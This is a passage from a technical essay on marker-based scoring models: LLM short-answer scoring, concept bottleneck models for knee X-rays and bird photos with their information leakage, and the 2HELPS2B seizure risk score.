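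Kim and colleagues suspect that a weighted sum is too simple for some questions. Question 7 asks for one character trait of a girl called Rose and one supporting detail, and its rubric gives no credit for a detail without a trait. A weighted sum over many statements can wrongly give credit to an answer that has several details but no trait. AnalyticScore scored 0.61 on this question, and the unrestricted model scored 0.72.

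The comparison with older systems is less reliable. The feature-based system AutoSAS averaged 0.56 in Kim and colleagues' rerun, but *Alice* (2026) lists its published average as 0.79. Some of the older systems may therefore be better than this comparison with AnalyticScore suggests.

### Seven people do the scorer's task

To check whether the labels mean what they should, Kim and colleagues had seven people do the same labelling task. Five were volunteers and two were authors of the paper, and all had PhD-level training and teaching experience. Each person labelled 50 answer-statement pairs in each of the three subject areas, using the model's definitions but without seeing its labels. The researchers chose roughly equal numbers of pairs that GPT-4.1 mini had labelled 0, 1 and 2, then reweighted the results to reflect how common each label is.

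They measured agreement among the seven with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but handles any number of raters. They then compared each scorer with the majority vote.

| | Agreement among people (alpha) | GPT-4.1 mini (QWK) | o4-mini (QWK) | Trained Llama (QWK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Informational texts | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
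| Literature | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The high values come mostly from the easy labels. People judged the statement absent in 70% to 86% of cases, and the scorers usually agreed. For partial paraphrases, the trained Llama's F1 was only about 0.2. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the scorer finds most of the cases people labelled "partial" and is usually right when it uses that label. QWK can stay high despite this weakness because confusing a partial paraphrase with either neighbouring label incurs only a quarter of the maximum penalty. A teacher with limited time should therefore check the 1s (partial paraphrases) first.

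Fifty pairs per subject are also too few for precise figures. A few changed labels could shift the result considerably, so the published 95% intervals, at most 0.02 wide, are implausibly narrow. The Llama model was trained on o4-mini's labels, yet it reached 0.81 on literature, where o4-mini reached only 0.50. Chance may explain much of that gap.

On literature, GPT-4.1 mini's labels agreed with people's much less than the trained Llama's did, but the grades were equally accurate, with a QWK of 0.60 for both. If the gap in agreement is real, accurate grades don't guarantee that the marker scores match human judgment, because the third phase can learn to use labels that a teacher would dispute.

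### Five tests of a marker list

Kim and colleagues tested whether the scorer applies the statements as people do. They did not test whether those are the right statements to look for, which would have required the exam designers' records of what each question was meant to measure. A developer needs several kinds of evidence to validate a full set of markers.

Experts first compare the list of markers with what the question should measure and look for gaps. AnalyticScore's method favours statements that many students make, so an unusual but correct argument may have no marker. Experts also reword any definition that has two readings. On Question 7, for example, Hardy (2026) reports in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* that language models often accepted "frustrated" or "helping" as one of Rose's character traits, though the first is a passing emotion and the second an action. A better definition might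 require that the trait outlast the scene, but Hardy saw little improvement after giving models more detailed instructions. Expert review can expose a vague or incomplete list, but it can't show that anyone will apply the definitions consistently.

To measure agreement between human raters, the developer must have them score the same cases without conferring. Low agreement means that the definitions or the raters' training needs work. High agreement is less conclusive, because two raters who both mistake length for good reasoning will agree and be wrong. The developer should also calculate agreement for each marker separately. Kim and colleagues' alphas pool many statements, so a few that people can't apply reliably could go unnoticed.

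Agreement among human graders doesn't show that a model can do the task. Hardy analysed 890 published results on the ASAP-SAS questions and found no reliable relation between how well human graders agreed on a question and how well language models matched them. On question 7, human graders reached a QWK of 0.97 and GPT-4 only 0.50. The models in the analysis are now old, but each new scorer still needs its own comparison with human raters. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) is a good example. Five experts first labelled the same material, and their pairwise kappas for one judgement ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. The model's kappa with their combined labels was 0.77, inside that range.

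Markers should also be distinct from one another. If two markers always rise and fall together, as some of the peer-review markers nearly do, they may measure the same thing. AnalyticScore reduces one cause of this by using a separate question for each statement, so that a general impression of the answer is less likely to affect every label. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) describes a similar precaution in the Duolingo English Test, where each score derived from a language model may count towards only one component of writing ability. But a high correlation doesn't prove that two markers are redundant, because good students tend to get several things right at once. A developer can tell which explanation applies by writing answers that contain one feature without the other and checking whether only one score changes.

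A known-groups test checks whether scores differ between cases that should differ. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had three language models score 996 science answers from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions, such as concept coverage and freedom from contradiction. The average was 3.08 for correct answers, 2.48 for incomplete ones, 1.57 for irrelevant ones, 1.27 for contradictory ones and 0.72 for those outside the subject. Scores must separate these groups to be useful, but a model could produce the same order by first deciding how good an answer was and then choosing five numbers to match. Zhao and Li's group averages combine the five dimensions, so they can't show whether contradictory answers lost their points for contradiction.

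Finally, scores must stay accurate for new populations and over time. *Alice*, a German benchmark of school science and mathematics answers, includes separate scores for named pieces of knowledge, such as reaction rate. One small model's QWK on these scores was 0.83 for new answers to questions in its training data but 0.65 for new questions. AnalyticScore's Llama was trained on all ten ASAP-SAS questions, so its agreement with human raters on a new question is unknown.

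Scores also need checking across different groups of students. In May 2024, Hardy gave ChatGPT the same third-grade story twice, changing only the description of its author from "White" to "Black", and the score fell from 1 to 0 out of 2. A single pair of runs proves little about bias in general, but a developer can repeat the swap hundreds of times. A scorer that works for this year's students may not work for next year's, and a company that updates its language model may change the scores even if the marker definitions stay the same. An exam board that runs its own copy of a trained open model can at least control when the model changes.

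### Why agreement between models misleads

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), an astronomy pilot, shows the danger of using a second language model to check the first. Developers may want to do this because human raters are slow and expensive. In the pilot, raters read 90 computer-generated research questions with summaries of later papers and labelled each question as answered, partly addressed, posed but still open, or not addressed.

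Two recent models from different companies, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the same label to 67 of the 90 questions, for a kappa of 0.60. The two human raters had a kappa of 0.17. Five models' agreement with the professional human rater ranged from 0.17 to 0.26. A developer who compared only the two recent models would have thought the labels far more reliable than they were.

The figure for human agreement is limited because one of the two raters, Mao, is not an expert, and some of the disagreement may reflect that difference in knowledge. But the models did hardly better against the professional rater, so their agreement with each other doesn't show that they were right. Mao blames the label definitions more than the models, and recommends using fewer labels, defining them by conditions a reader can check, and measuring human agreement before evaluating a model.

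Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found the same pattern in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, which compared models' scores on seven sets of material, including learners' essays and chatbot replies. The average QWK between models ranged from 0.38 to 0.70 across the sets, while their average QWK with the human labels ranged from 0.18 to 0.53. When Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer, was most confident and wrong, the other models made the same error 96% of the time, compared with about half the time if the errors had been independent.

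Noisy human labels account for part of the gap. On the six sets with several human raters, each rater's QWK with the average of the others was only 0.29 to 0.52, and the models did slightly better than the raters on four of those sets. But on the essays, the raters reached 0.50 and the models 0.18, so the models shared a fault there that noisy labels don't explain.

Adding more models helps less than it seems to, because models share some errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. Ten judges with that correlation carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones (10 / [1 + 9 × 0.21]). Some shared errors may come from hard cases. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) raises this possibility for 38 items in one test on which all 32 models contradicted the human label.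 A developer can't tell from the model scores alone whether this is the reason.

### What counts as correct when experts disagree

Kim and colleagues treated the majority vote of their seven raters as the correct label and broke ties at random. Rao and Callison-Burch rounded the raters' average to the nearest level. On the essays, 47% of those averages fell exactly halfway between two levels, so rounding halves up determined nearly half of the "correct" scores. Rules like these produce a label even when the raters have no common standard.

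The right response depends on why the raters disagree. If someone misread an answer, a larger panel will usually outvote the mistake. If the definition is vague, the developer should rewrite it and have people score the cases again. But raters may also understand the definition and disagree about what it should accept. One teacher may accept "pandas only eat bamboo" as a direct paraphrase of "pandas are specialists" because the student has clearly grasped the idea, while another wants the general claim. A vote shows which view is more common, but the exam board still has to decide which to adopt and write that decision into the definition. Dermatologists who disagree about the visible features of a mole face a similar choice.

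A teacher who changes a marker score from 0 to 2 may have found an error, or she may be applying a more generous standard than her colleagues. In the second case, her students get better grades than equally good students elsewhere. The board could have a second teacher rescore a sample of the corrected answers without seeing the first teacher's changes, and investigate markers on which the two teachers often disagree.

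It could also keep the individual ratings from the validation study, so that a teacher could see whether all seven raters agreed on a statement or split four to three. AnalyticScore's repeated votes don't show this, because they measure how consistently one model answers, and a model can give the same answer every time on a point where teachers disagree.

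## Knee X-rays: a neural network made to predict clinical findings first

The scorers in the last two cases were language models working from written definitions. A developer can also train a scorer on cases that experts have already labelled. Koh and colleagues did this in their concept bottleneck models, which they trained to grade osteoarthritis from knee X-rays and to name the species of a bird in a photograph. Earlier systems had also predicted markers first and then used them to predict the answer, but networks trained to go straight from image to answer had become more accurate. Koh and colleagues wanted to know whether a modern network would still lose accuracy if it had to predict the markers first, and whether correcting its marker scores would improve its answers.

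### The X-rays and the birds

The X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study that followed people who had the disease or were at high risk of it. The data contain 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 people. Radiologists graded every knee on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, a standard measure of severity. The ten markers are five findings, each recorded separately for the inner and outer side of the knee: a narrowed joint space, bone spurs on the femur, bone spurs on the tibia, sclerosis (hardened bone) on the femur, and sclerosis on the tibia. Koh and colleagues dropped eight other findings, such as cysts, that were absent from at least 95% of the training data. The network had too few examples to learn them, and including them made the predicted grades worse.

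The task suits markers unusually well, because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade. But the labels are flawed because the Initiative recorded narrowing for everyone and the other findings only for people who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues entered zero for the missing findings, then merged grades 0 and 1 because the findings no longer distinguished them. A recorded bone spur therefore also indicates that the person reached grade 2 at some point, which probably makes the markers look more predictive than they would be in a clinic.

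The bird dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each attribute in each photograph was judged by only one crowdworker, who was not a bird expert, and workers used different words for similar colors, such as "red" and "rufous" for a belly. To remove this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave all its members the same labels. If most crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow gets that label, even if it is wrong for the bird in a particular photograph. They kept the 112 attributes that apply to at least ten species.

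### Three ways to train the two halves

Write c for the true marker values that people recorded for a training case, and L for a loss, a number that grows with the size of an error. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the scorer g and the classifier f:

- In independent training, g learns to predict c from the image, and f learns to predict the label from c. The classifier minimises the total of L(f(c), y) and first meets the scorer's output when the model is in use.
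- In sequential training, g learns in the same way, but f then learns from g's scores. It minimises the total of L(f(g(x)), y).
- In joint training, both halves learn at once by minimising the total of L(f(g(x)), y) + λ × L(g(x), c). The number λ sets how much errors in the marker scores count. At λ = 0 they don't count at all, and the result is an unrestricted model.

Only independent training fully separates the scorer from the classifier. In sequential training, the scorer is trained without the label, but the classifier can learn to use any information in the scores. Joint training also adjusts the scorer to suit the classifier. The peer-review detector and AnalyticScore are both sequential, since their classifiers learned from a language model's scores.

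Independent training has its own cost, the mismatch described earlier between true values and a scorer's estimates.

### Accuracy against the unrestricted model

The knee X-ray task uses root mean square error (RMSE), which measures how far predictions typically are from the radiologists' grade and gives extra weight to large errors. After the merger, the grades run from 0 to 3.

| Model | Knee grade (RMSE) | Bird species (share wrong) |
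|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Unrestricted | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee X-rays, the marker layer did not make predictions worse, and the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the unrestricted one. On the bird task, the independent and sequential models made over a third more errors than the unrestricted model, and joint training removed most of that difference.

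The unrestricted model was at a disadvantage because it was not trained on the marker labels. Koh and colleagues also trained a network that predicted the markers as a side task without having to base its answer on them. Its RMSE on knees was 0.425, and its error rate on birds was 16.2%, the lowest of all the models. So part of the marker models' success on knees probably comes from the additional labels. A developer could get that benefit without a marker layer, but then changing a marker score would not change the answer.

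The marker layer also reduced the number of X-rays needed. The sequential model matched the unrestricted model with about a quarter of the training data, roughly 5,300 observations instead of 21,340. However, each of those observations needs ten marker labels as well as a grade, so the smaller set contains about 59,000 labels and the larger one 21,340. The reduction is worthwhile if X-rays are scarce and a radiologist who is already looking at one can add the findings with little extra work. The marker layer did not reduce the amount of data needed for the bird task.

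In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The unrestricted model misclassified 63% of the birds, and the marker models misclassified 48% to 50%. Many species share each marker, so a given wing colour appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made the background less useful for scoring that marker.

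### Corrections by a program that knew the answers

Koh and colleagues tested interventions without human participants, using a program to replace marker scores with the recorded true values. For knees, the program began with the finding whose correction had helped most on a separate set of X-rays. Correcting two of the ten findings cut the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, the program corrected groups of related attributes, such as all the wing colours, in random order, and a large gain required correcting several groups.

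The gain in accuracy from corrections depended on the training scheme and the classifier. The independent model was slightly less accurate at first but the most accurate once the program had corrected all ten findings, because its classifier had learned from true values. One joint model, trained on knee X-rays with λ = 0.01, got slightly worse when true values replaced its scores. A weighted sum gained less from corrections than a small neural network did, although the two had been about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference.

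A radiologist would probably improve the model's predictions less than the program did, because the program took its "true" values from the study's records and so could not misread an X-ray. For most findings, those values came from a single radiologist, and another might disagree. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist and the model might do better together than either alone, but say that showing this would take more careful studies with people. Other researchers have since run tests with real users.

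### Information in the decimals

Correcting the joint model's scores made its predictions worse, which is a sign of leakage. A scorer usually returns a number such as 0.93 or 0.07 rather than a plain yes or no, and the decimals can carry information unrelated to the marker.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest demonstration. They trained a classifier to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two markers, "is a four" and "is a five", on a set of digits that contained no fours or fives. The true value of both markers was always "no", so a classifier that used only their meaning could do no better than 50%. With the scorer's actual outputs, it reached 69%. The scores vary with how much each digit looks like a four or a five. One shape might get 0.04 and another 0.001. Both round to "no", but the difference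 helps the classifier predict which digit it is. Training was sequential, so the scorer was not trained on the labels "odd" and "even".

Joint training can make the effect much stronger. In a second experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated facts were true, but only two of the facts had markers. When those two disagreed, the label depended on the third, so the true marker values couldn't determine it. A classifier given the true values had an AUC of 0.875, while a jointly trained network with the same two markers reached 0.999. Each of the network's two scores also predicted the third fact, with an AUC of about 0.75.

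Leakage can raise accuracy and spoil corrections at the same time. Suppose a scorer for bone spurs gives the following scores:

| | Mild disease | Severe disease |
|---|---|---|
| No bone spur | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Bone spur | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Suppose also that half of all knees have a spur, and that half of the knees in each row have severe disease. With a cut-off at 0.5, the scorer is right about every spur, so a check of its marker accuracy would show no errors. Knowing whether a knee has a spur doesn't help predict severity, but a classifier that has learned to answer "severe" for scores near 0.4 or 0.9 predicts severity correctly for every knee.

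Suppose a new knee has a spur and mild disease, but the scorer misses the spur and returns 0.1. The classifier labels the knee "mild", which happens to be correct. A radiologist then notices the spur and changes the score to 1. The nearest score in the training data is 0.9, so her accurate correction changes the label to "severe", which is wrong. If she replaced every score with the true 0 or 1, the classifier would label every knee with a spur severe and every other knee mild, and its accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%.

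Rounding the scores removes the decimals. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an artificial task whose markers are uninformative by design. A classifier using unrounded scores was still highly accurate, and rounding lowered its accuracy to about 0.5, as expected with uninformative markers. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that rounding may not always be enough, because even a modest number of meaningless yes/no scores can together carry a good deal of information about an image. A classifier trained independently is not trained on the scorer's outputs, so it cannot learn such patterns.

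They also suggest using the difference to check the list of markers, which probably needs work if a classifier does much better with unrounded scores than with rounded ones.

### Two measures of leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* proposes two measures based on information theory. Entropy, H, is the uncertainty about a quantity, which is one bit for a fair coin toss. Mutual information, I, is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Let cᵢ be the true value of marker i and ĉᵢ its score. The concepts-task leakage of marker i is

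CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ, y)/H(y)).

Leakage is how much more information the score gives about the label than the true marker does, as a share of the total uncertainty about the label. In the bone-spur example, the score gives complete information about severity and the true marker gives none, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

The interconcept leakage between markers i and j is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

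Interconcept leakage measures how much more information the two scores share than the two true markers do. Suppose a narrowed joint space is unrelated to both spurs and severity, is present in half of all knees, and gets scores in the same four-value pattern. Each score then has an entropy of 2 bits, and the two scores share 1 bit, which is the severity of the disease. The true markers share no information, so the interconcept leakage is 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5. Real scores can take any value between 0 and 1, so researchers have to estimate these quantities from samples.

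Ordinary accuracy figures can show no sign of leakage. In one experiment with pictures of simple shapes, two models that differed only in λ both had perfect accuracy on markers and labels. Replacing all scores with true values left one model's label accuracy unchanged but lowered the other's by 67 percentage points. Across eight datasets or variants, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was weakest on photographs of skin lesions, one of the two sets of real images.

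In the experiments, leakage rose when training gave little weight to marker errors, when the scores could carry much more information than a yes or no, and when markers were missing. It usually also rose when the classifier was a weighted sum but the true rule was not. Choosing a weighted sum to keep the second step readable can therefore make the scores less trustworthy in a jointly trained model.

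Concepts-task leakage is a difference between two totals, so it can miss leakage when a poor scorer loses real information about the marker but picks up a similar amount of unrelated information about the label. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by measuring I(y; ĉ | c), the information that the scores add about the label beyond what all the true marker values provide. They estimate it by training one classifier on the true values alone and another on the true values plus the scores, then comparing their losses. They tested the measure mainly on synthetic data, where it usually fell as they reduced the leakage.

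### Whether leakage is always a fault

Critics think leakage defeats the purpose of the markers. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* makes the best case for this view with the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using markers such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no marker records. During training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the tumour-grade score. A doctor supervising the model then can't see from that score what the recommendation is really based on, and if she corrects the grade, she also changes the model's information about spread.

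Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that marker lists are nearly always incomplete. If the markers leave out something the label depends on, a model with pure scores can't be accurate, so people won't use it, and it can't fully explain the right answer either. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that critics call leaky models "uninterpretable" without saying what measurement would prove them wrong.

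The proposal is to control leakage instead of eliminating it. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the leaked part contains everything about the label that the image shows but the markers do not capture. The second, localisation, is that information about each marker stays in the part of the model that a user changes when correcting that marker. To encourage both, the developer penalises wrong answers that the model gives during training when all its marker scores are correct.

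Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the birds with only 22 of the 112 markers. An independent model identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model, with the 22 markers plus 500 values with no assigned meaning, did so 73.3% of the time. Its marker scores were almost as accurate (an AUC of 93.65%, against 93.90%), and it gained more from corrections. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.31 of the five values with the largest weights. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. Without the new penalty, the hybrid and independent models shared 2.01.

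This result refutes the claim that leakage must ruin interventions, but it doesn't show that a user could follow how the hybrid reaches its predictions. Most of the 26-point gain must have come through the 500 unnamed values, and many small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The hybrid isn't a marker-based classifier by the definition at the start, because its second step has a side channel.

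The bridge engineer who allowed for the diverted lorries would have a reason to prefer a pure model, though Espinosa Zarlenga sees little reason to choose one that is so much less accurate. With a leaky model, the engineer couldn't tell whether the prediction already reflected traffic, and she might count it twice or not at all. The doctor who knows from a scan that the cancer has spread has the same problem. A hybrid suits users who mainly want accurate answers and the chance to give the model a hint, but someone who has to combine the model's answer with outside knowledge needs to know what it left out.

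*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026) is a joint paper by researchers from both camps. Its co-authors include Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, and Banerji also co-wrote the paper with the biopsy example. It proves that the two conditions are not enough. Even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as nearly as one likes, replacing wrong scores with true ones can, in some cases, do an arbitrarily large amount of harm. The classifier receives the corrected score together with leftover values that the network computed from the original image, and it may respond badly to the combination. The theorem does not establish how common such cases are.

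The penalty tests the model with all its scores corrected, but in practice a busy user corrects only one or two. Suppose a classifier adds up the scores for bone spurs and narrowing. The true values are 1 and 0, and the scorer returns 0.6 and 0.4. The total of 1.0 is correct because the errors cancel. Correcting only the spur score raises the total to 1.4, and correcting both brings it back to 1.0. Averaging over many cases, Verghese and colleagues found that the penalty reduced the harm from full correction but did not reliably prevent harm from partial correction, especially when markers were missing. A second penalty, for any added correction that makes the answer worse, substantially reduced this harm without lowering accuracy.

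### Testing the dispute on cartoon robots

With real images, nobody knows which markers are missing. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore created pictures of two kinds of robot, Glorps and Drents, and wrote the rule that determines a robot's kind from its body parts. An unrestricted network classified 88% of the robots correctly. The table shows two marker models before and after a program supplied the true value of every marker whose prediction was uncertain. The standard model has one score per marker. The embedding model represents each marker by a list of numbers, which can allow a lot of leakage.

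| Source of the markers | Standard, before | Standard, after | Embedding, before | Embedding, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 84.2% | 89.2% |
| A list that annotators might plausibly make | 77.6% | 85.7% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| The same list, labelled by a machine | 71.9% | 53.6% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| A list written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 85.3% | 85.2% |

With the right markers, the standard model became more accurate than the unrestricted model after correction. The annotators' list is incomplete because it includes only the six foot shapes in the training pictures, while 40% of the test robots have other feet. The fully corrected standard model was right 77% of the time on those robots and 92% of the time on the rest. With this list, the embedding model did better than the standard model both before and after correction, as Espinosa Zarlenga would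 predict, but it still didn't beat the unrestricted model.

The last two rows support the critics. Replacing the standard model's scores with the true values made it much less accurate. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues instead rounded each of the model's own scores to 0 or 1. This changed none of its answers about the markers, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the model must have been relying on the decimals. The embedding model avoided this loss, but its users would have gained nothing by correcting its scores.

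With the robots, accuracy also depended on who made the corrections. With the true rule's markers, a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time raised the standard model's accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6% by correcting at most one marker per robot. When the expert could correct every uncertain marker, accuracy rose only to 86.0%, presumably because the additional corrections included more mistakes. A language model that was also right about 80% of the time, and could also correct every uncertain marker, brought no improvement, and accuracy ended at 83.6%. Its errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the marker that most often needed correcting.

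Constraints set by experts can backfire in a related way. Skirzyński and colleagues did not allow a negative weight for knees in the classifier, a rule a practitioner might reasonably choose. Accuracy before correction improved because the scorer could only guess about knees and the classifier no longer used the guess. But correcting every marker then added only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8.

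### When a foundation model supplies the labels

Few hospitals have tens of thousands of X-rays with ten expert findings each, so many developers use a foundation model, a general-purpose model trained on huge amounts of text or images, to label the markers in their training data. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared the labels of three such models with human ones. They measured precision, the share of reported markers that are present, and recall, the share of present markers that the model reports.

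The quality of the machine-made labels varied widely between tasks. On birds, a model called Grounding DINO had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. On celebrities' faces, the best model had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. On computer-drawn shapes, no model had a precision above 0.32. Debole and colleagues suspect that these pictures were too unlike the models' training data. Even the good result for birds is uncertain. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) points out that the human labels are noisy, so agreement with them may not reflect the true quality of a machine's labels.

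A classifier can predict the label well even when its marker scores are poor. On the shapes, one classifier trained with machine supervision had an F1 of 0.96 for the label, close to the 0.99 of a model trained on the correct marker labels. But its marker scores had an average AUC of 0.31, against 0.99, so they were no guide to the markers. Debole and colleagues also measured leakage, by comparing how well the label can be predicted from the scores of the least relevant markers and from those markers' true values. On the faces, leakage (on a scale from 0 to 1) ranged from 0.42 to 0.99 for the machine-supervised models and was 0.41 for the model with human labels. On the birds, it was 0.01 to 0.02 for the machine-supervised models and 0.10 for the model with human labels, so machine labels do not always make leakage worse.

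*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes measuring the uncertainty of each machine-made label and accounting for it in training. This should help with uncertain labels, but it can't supply knowledge that the foundation model lacks, and Espinosa Zarlenga doubts that foundation models can recognise the markers of highly specialised fields. None of these studies tested machine labels on knee X-rays. A hospital that wanted to use such labels could compare them with radiologists' labels on a few hundred images, then check whether entering the radiologists' values improves the predicted grades.

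## Seizure risk in intensive care: point scores that clinicians add up by hand

The knee study used a neural network to score markers, but clinicians can also score markers by eye and add up the points in their heads. One such score, 2HELPS2B, estimates the risk that a seriously ill patient will have a seizure. Seizures in intensive care often cause no visible convulsions, and doctors can detect those seizures only with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Continuous EEG is expensive, so hospitals must decide whom to monitor and for how long.

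### Six markers and a total

Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) derived the score in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, using 5,427 EEG recordings from three American hospitals. Of these recordings, 719 included a seizure. Five of the score's six markers describe the EEG, and the sixth comes from the patient's history.

| Marker | Points |
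|---|---|
| A burst of at least six regular waves, faster than 4 per second, that ends within 10 seconds | 2 |
| Sharp waves at regular intervals or slow rhythmic waves on one side of the brain, or separate series of sharp waves on both sides | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than 2 per second (slow rhythmic waves across the whole brain don't count) | 1 |
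| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A past seizure, or a recent event that looked like one | 1 |

The clinician adds up the points and looks up the risk. The last two rows show how many patients with each total had a seizure in the original data and in a later validation study.

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |
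| Seizures, original data | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% | 92% |
| Seizures, validation | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% (5 or more) | |

The predicted risks fit the same logistic formula as the bridge example, with an intercept of −3 and a weight of 1 per point:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − total)).

Each point therefore multiplies the odds of a seizure by e, or about 2.7.

Suppose a woman has bled into her brain, and her right arm twitched on the way to hospital. The EEG shows sharp waves on the left side once a second, with fast activity on top. She gets one point each for the twitching, the one-sided pattern and the fast activity, so her total is 3 and her seizure risk is 50%. If a second reader decides that the fast activity came from a muscle in her scalp, the total drops to 2 and the risk to 27%.

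Such disagreements may be common. The people who supplied the original data had passed an exam on the standard EEG terms, but *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports only moderate agreement among 124 raters who sorted short EEG segments into six categories. Two raters gave the same label 52% of the time on average (kappa 0.42). The categories included both of the one-sided patterns in the table. Confusing those two wouldn't change a patient's total, because either one adds the same point, but confusing a one-sided pattern with one across the whole brain could. The raters labelled ten seconds at a time, so a clinician with a full hour of EEG may do better.

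### How a computer chooses whole-number points

Older point scores came from experts' judgement or from a logistic regression with rounded weights. Rounding can badly distort a score. If a regression gives five markers a weight of 0.4 each, rounding turns all five weights into zeros, even though a patient with all five markers has about seven times the odds of a seizure as a patient with none.

Struck and colleagues instead used RiskSLIM, a method that Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin developed to search directly for the best whole-number score. For n patients, it minimises

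(1/n) × Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢzᵢ)) + C × (number of markers used).

Here zᵢ is patient i's total plus the intercept, and yᵢ is 1 if the patient had a seizure and −1 if not. The first part is the prediction loss, which is small when the predicted probability of the actual outcome was high. With 2HELPS2B's points, a patient with a total of 0 adds 0.05 to the sum if she has no seizure and 3.05 if she has one. The second part is a penalty, so an extra marker is included only if it reduces the average loss by more than C.

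Struck and colleagues also limited the score to six markers and the points to whole numbers from −10 to 10. The 29 available variables still allow about 30 trillion six-marker scores, before counting the choice of intercept. The software discards whole groups of scores, rather than testing each one, once it can prove that none in the group would beat the best score found so far.

They compared the result with models fitted by penalised logistic regression, a standard method. They measured AUC and calibration error, the typical gap between the predicted risk and the share of patients who had a seizure.

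| Model | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 2HELPS2B | 0.819 | 2.7% |
| Standard method, same limits | 0.821 | 8.9% |
| Standard method, 21 variables and fractional weights | 0.837 | 2.0% |

Under the same limits, the standard method ranked patients just as well but estimated their risks much less accurately. Cutting the variables from 21 to six and using whole-number points lowered AUC by 0.018. All three models use findings that EEG readers had already named, so comparing them doesn't show how much more a neural network could learn from the raw EEG.

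### Tests in other hospitals

The 2017 study took its markers from the whole recording, so some may have appeared only after the patient's first seizure. Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, therefore also tested whether the first hour of EEG could predict later seizures. They reviewed the records of 2,111 patients at six hospitals in the United States and Belgium. Scores from the whole recording had an AUC of 0.804 and a calibration error of 4.0%. The table covers patients who had no seizure in the first hour.

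| Total after one hour | Patients | Later seizure | Recommended monitoring | Chance of missing a seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 594 | 3.1% | 1 hour | 3.1% |
| 1 | 597 | 12.0% | 12 hours | 4.0% |
| 2 or more | 310 | 26.6% | At least 24 hours | 3.1% |

The woman with the brain bleed should have at least 24 hours of EEG whether her total is 3 or 2, so the disagreement over the fast activity doesn't change the recommendation. If her doctors also concluded that her arm had only shivered, her total would drop to 1 and the recommended EEG time would drop to 12 hours.

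The recommended times keep the chance of missing a seizure below 5%. For a limit of 2%, patients with no points would need 3.3 hours of monitoring, those with one point 29 hours and the rest about 30. The formula doesn't determine which limit to use. Jake Remaly reported in *The Hospitalist* that two commentators on the 2017 study, Czeisler and Claassen, thought it unclear what level of risk is acceptable.

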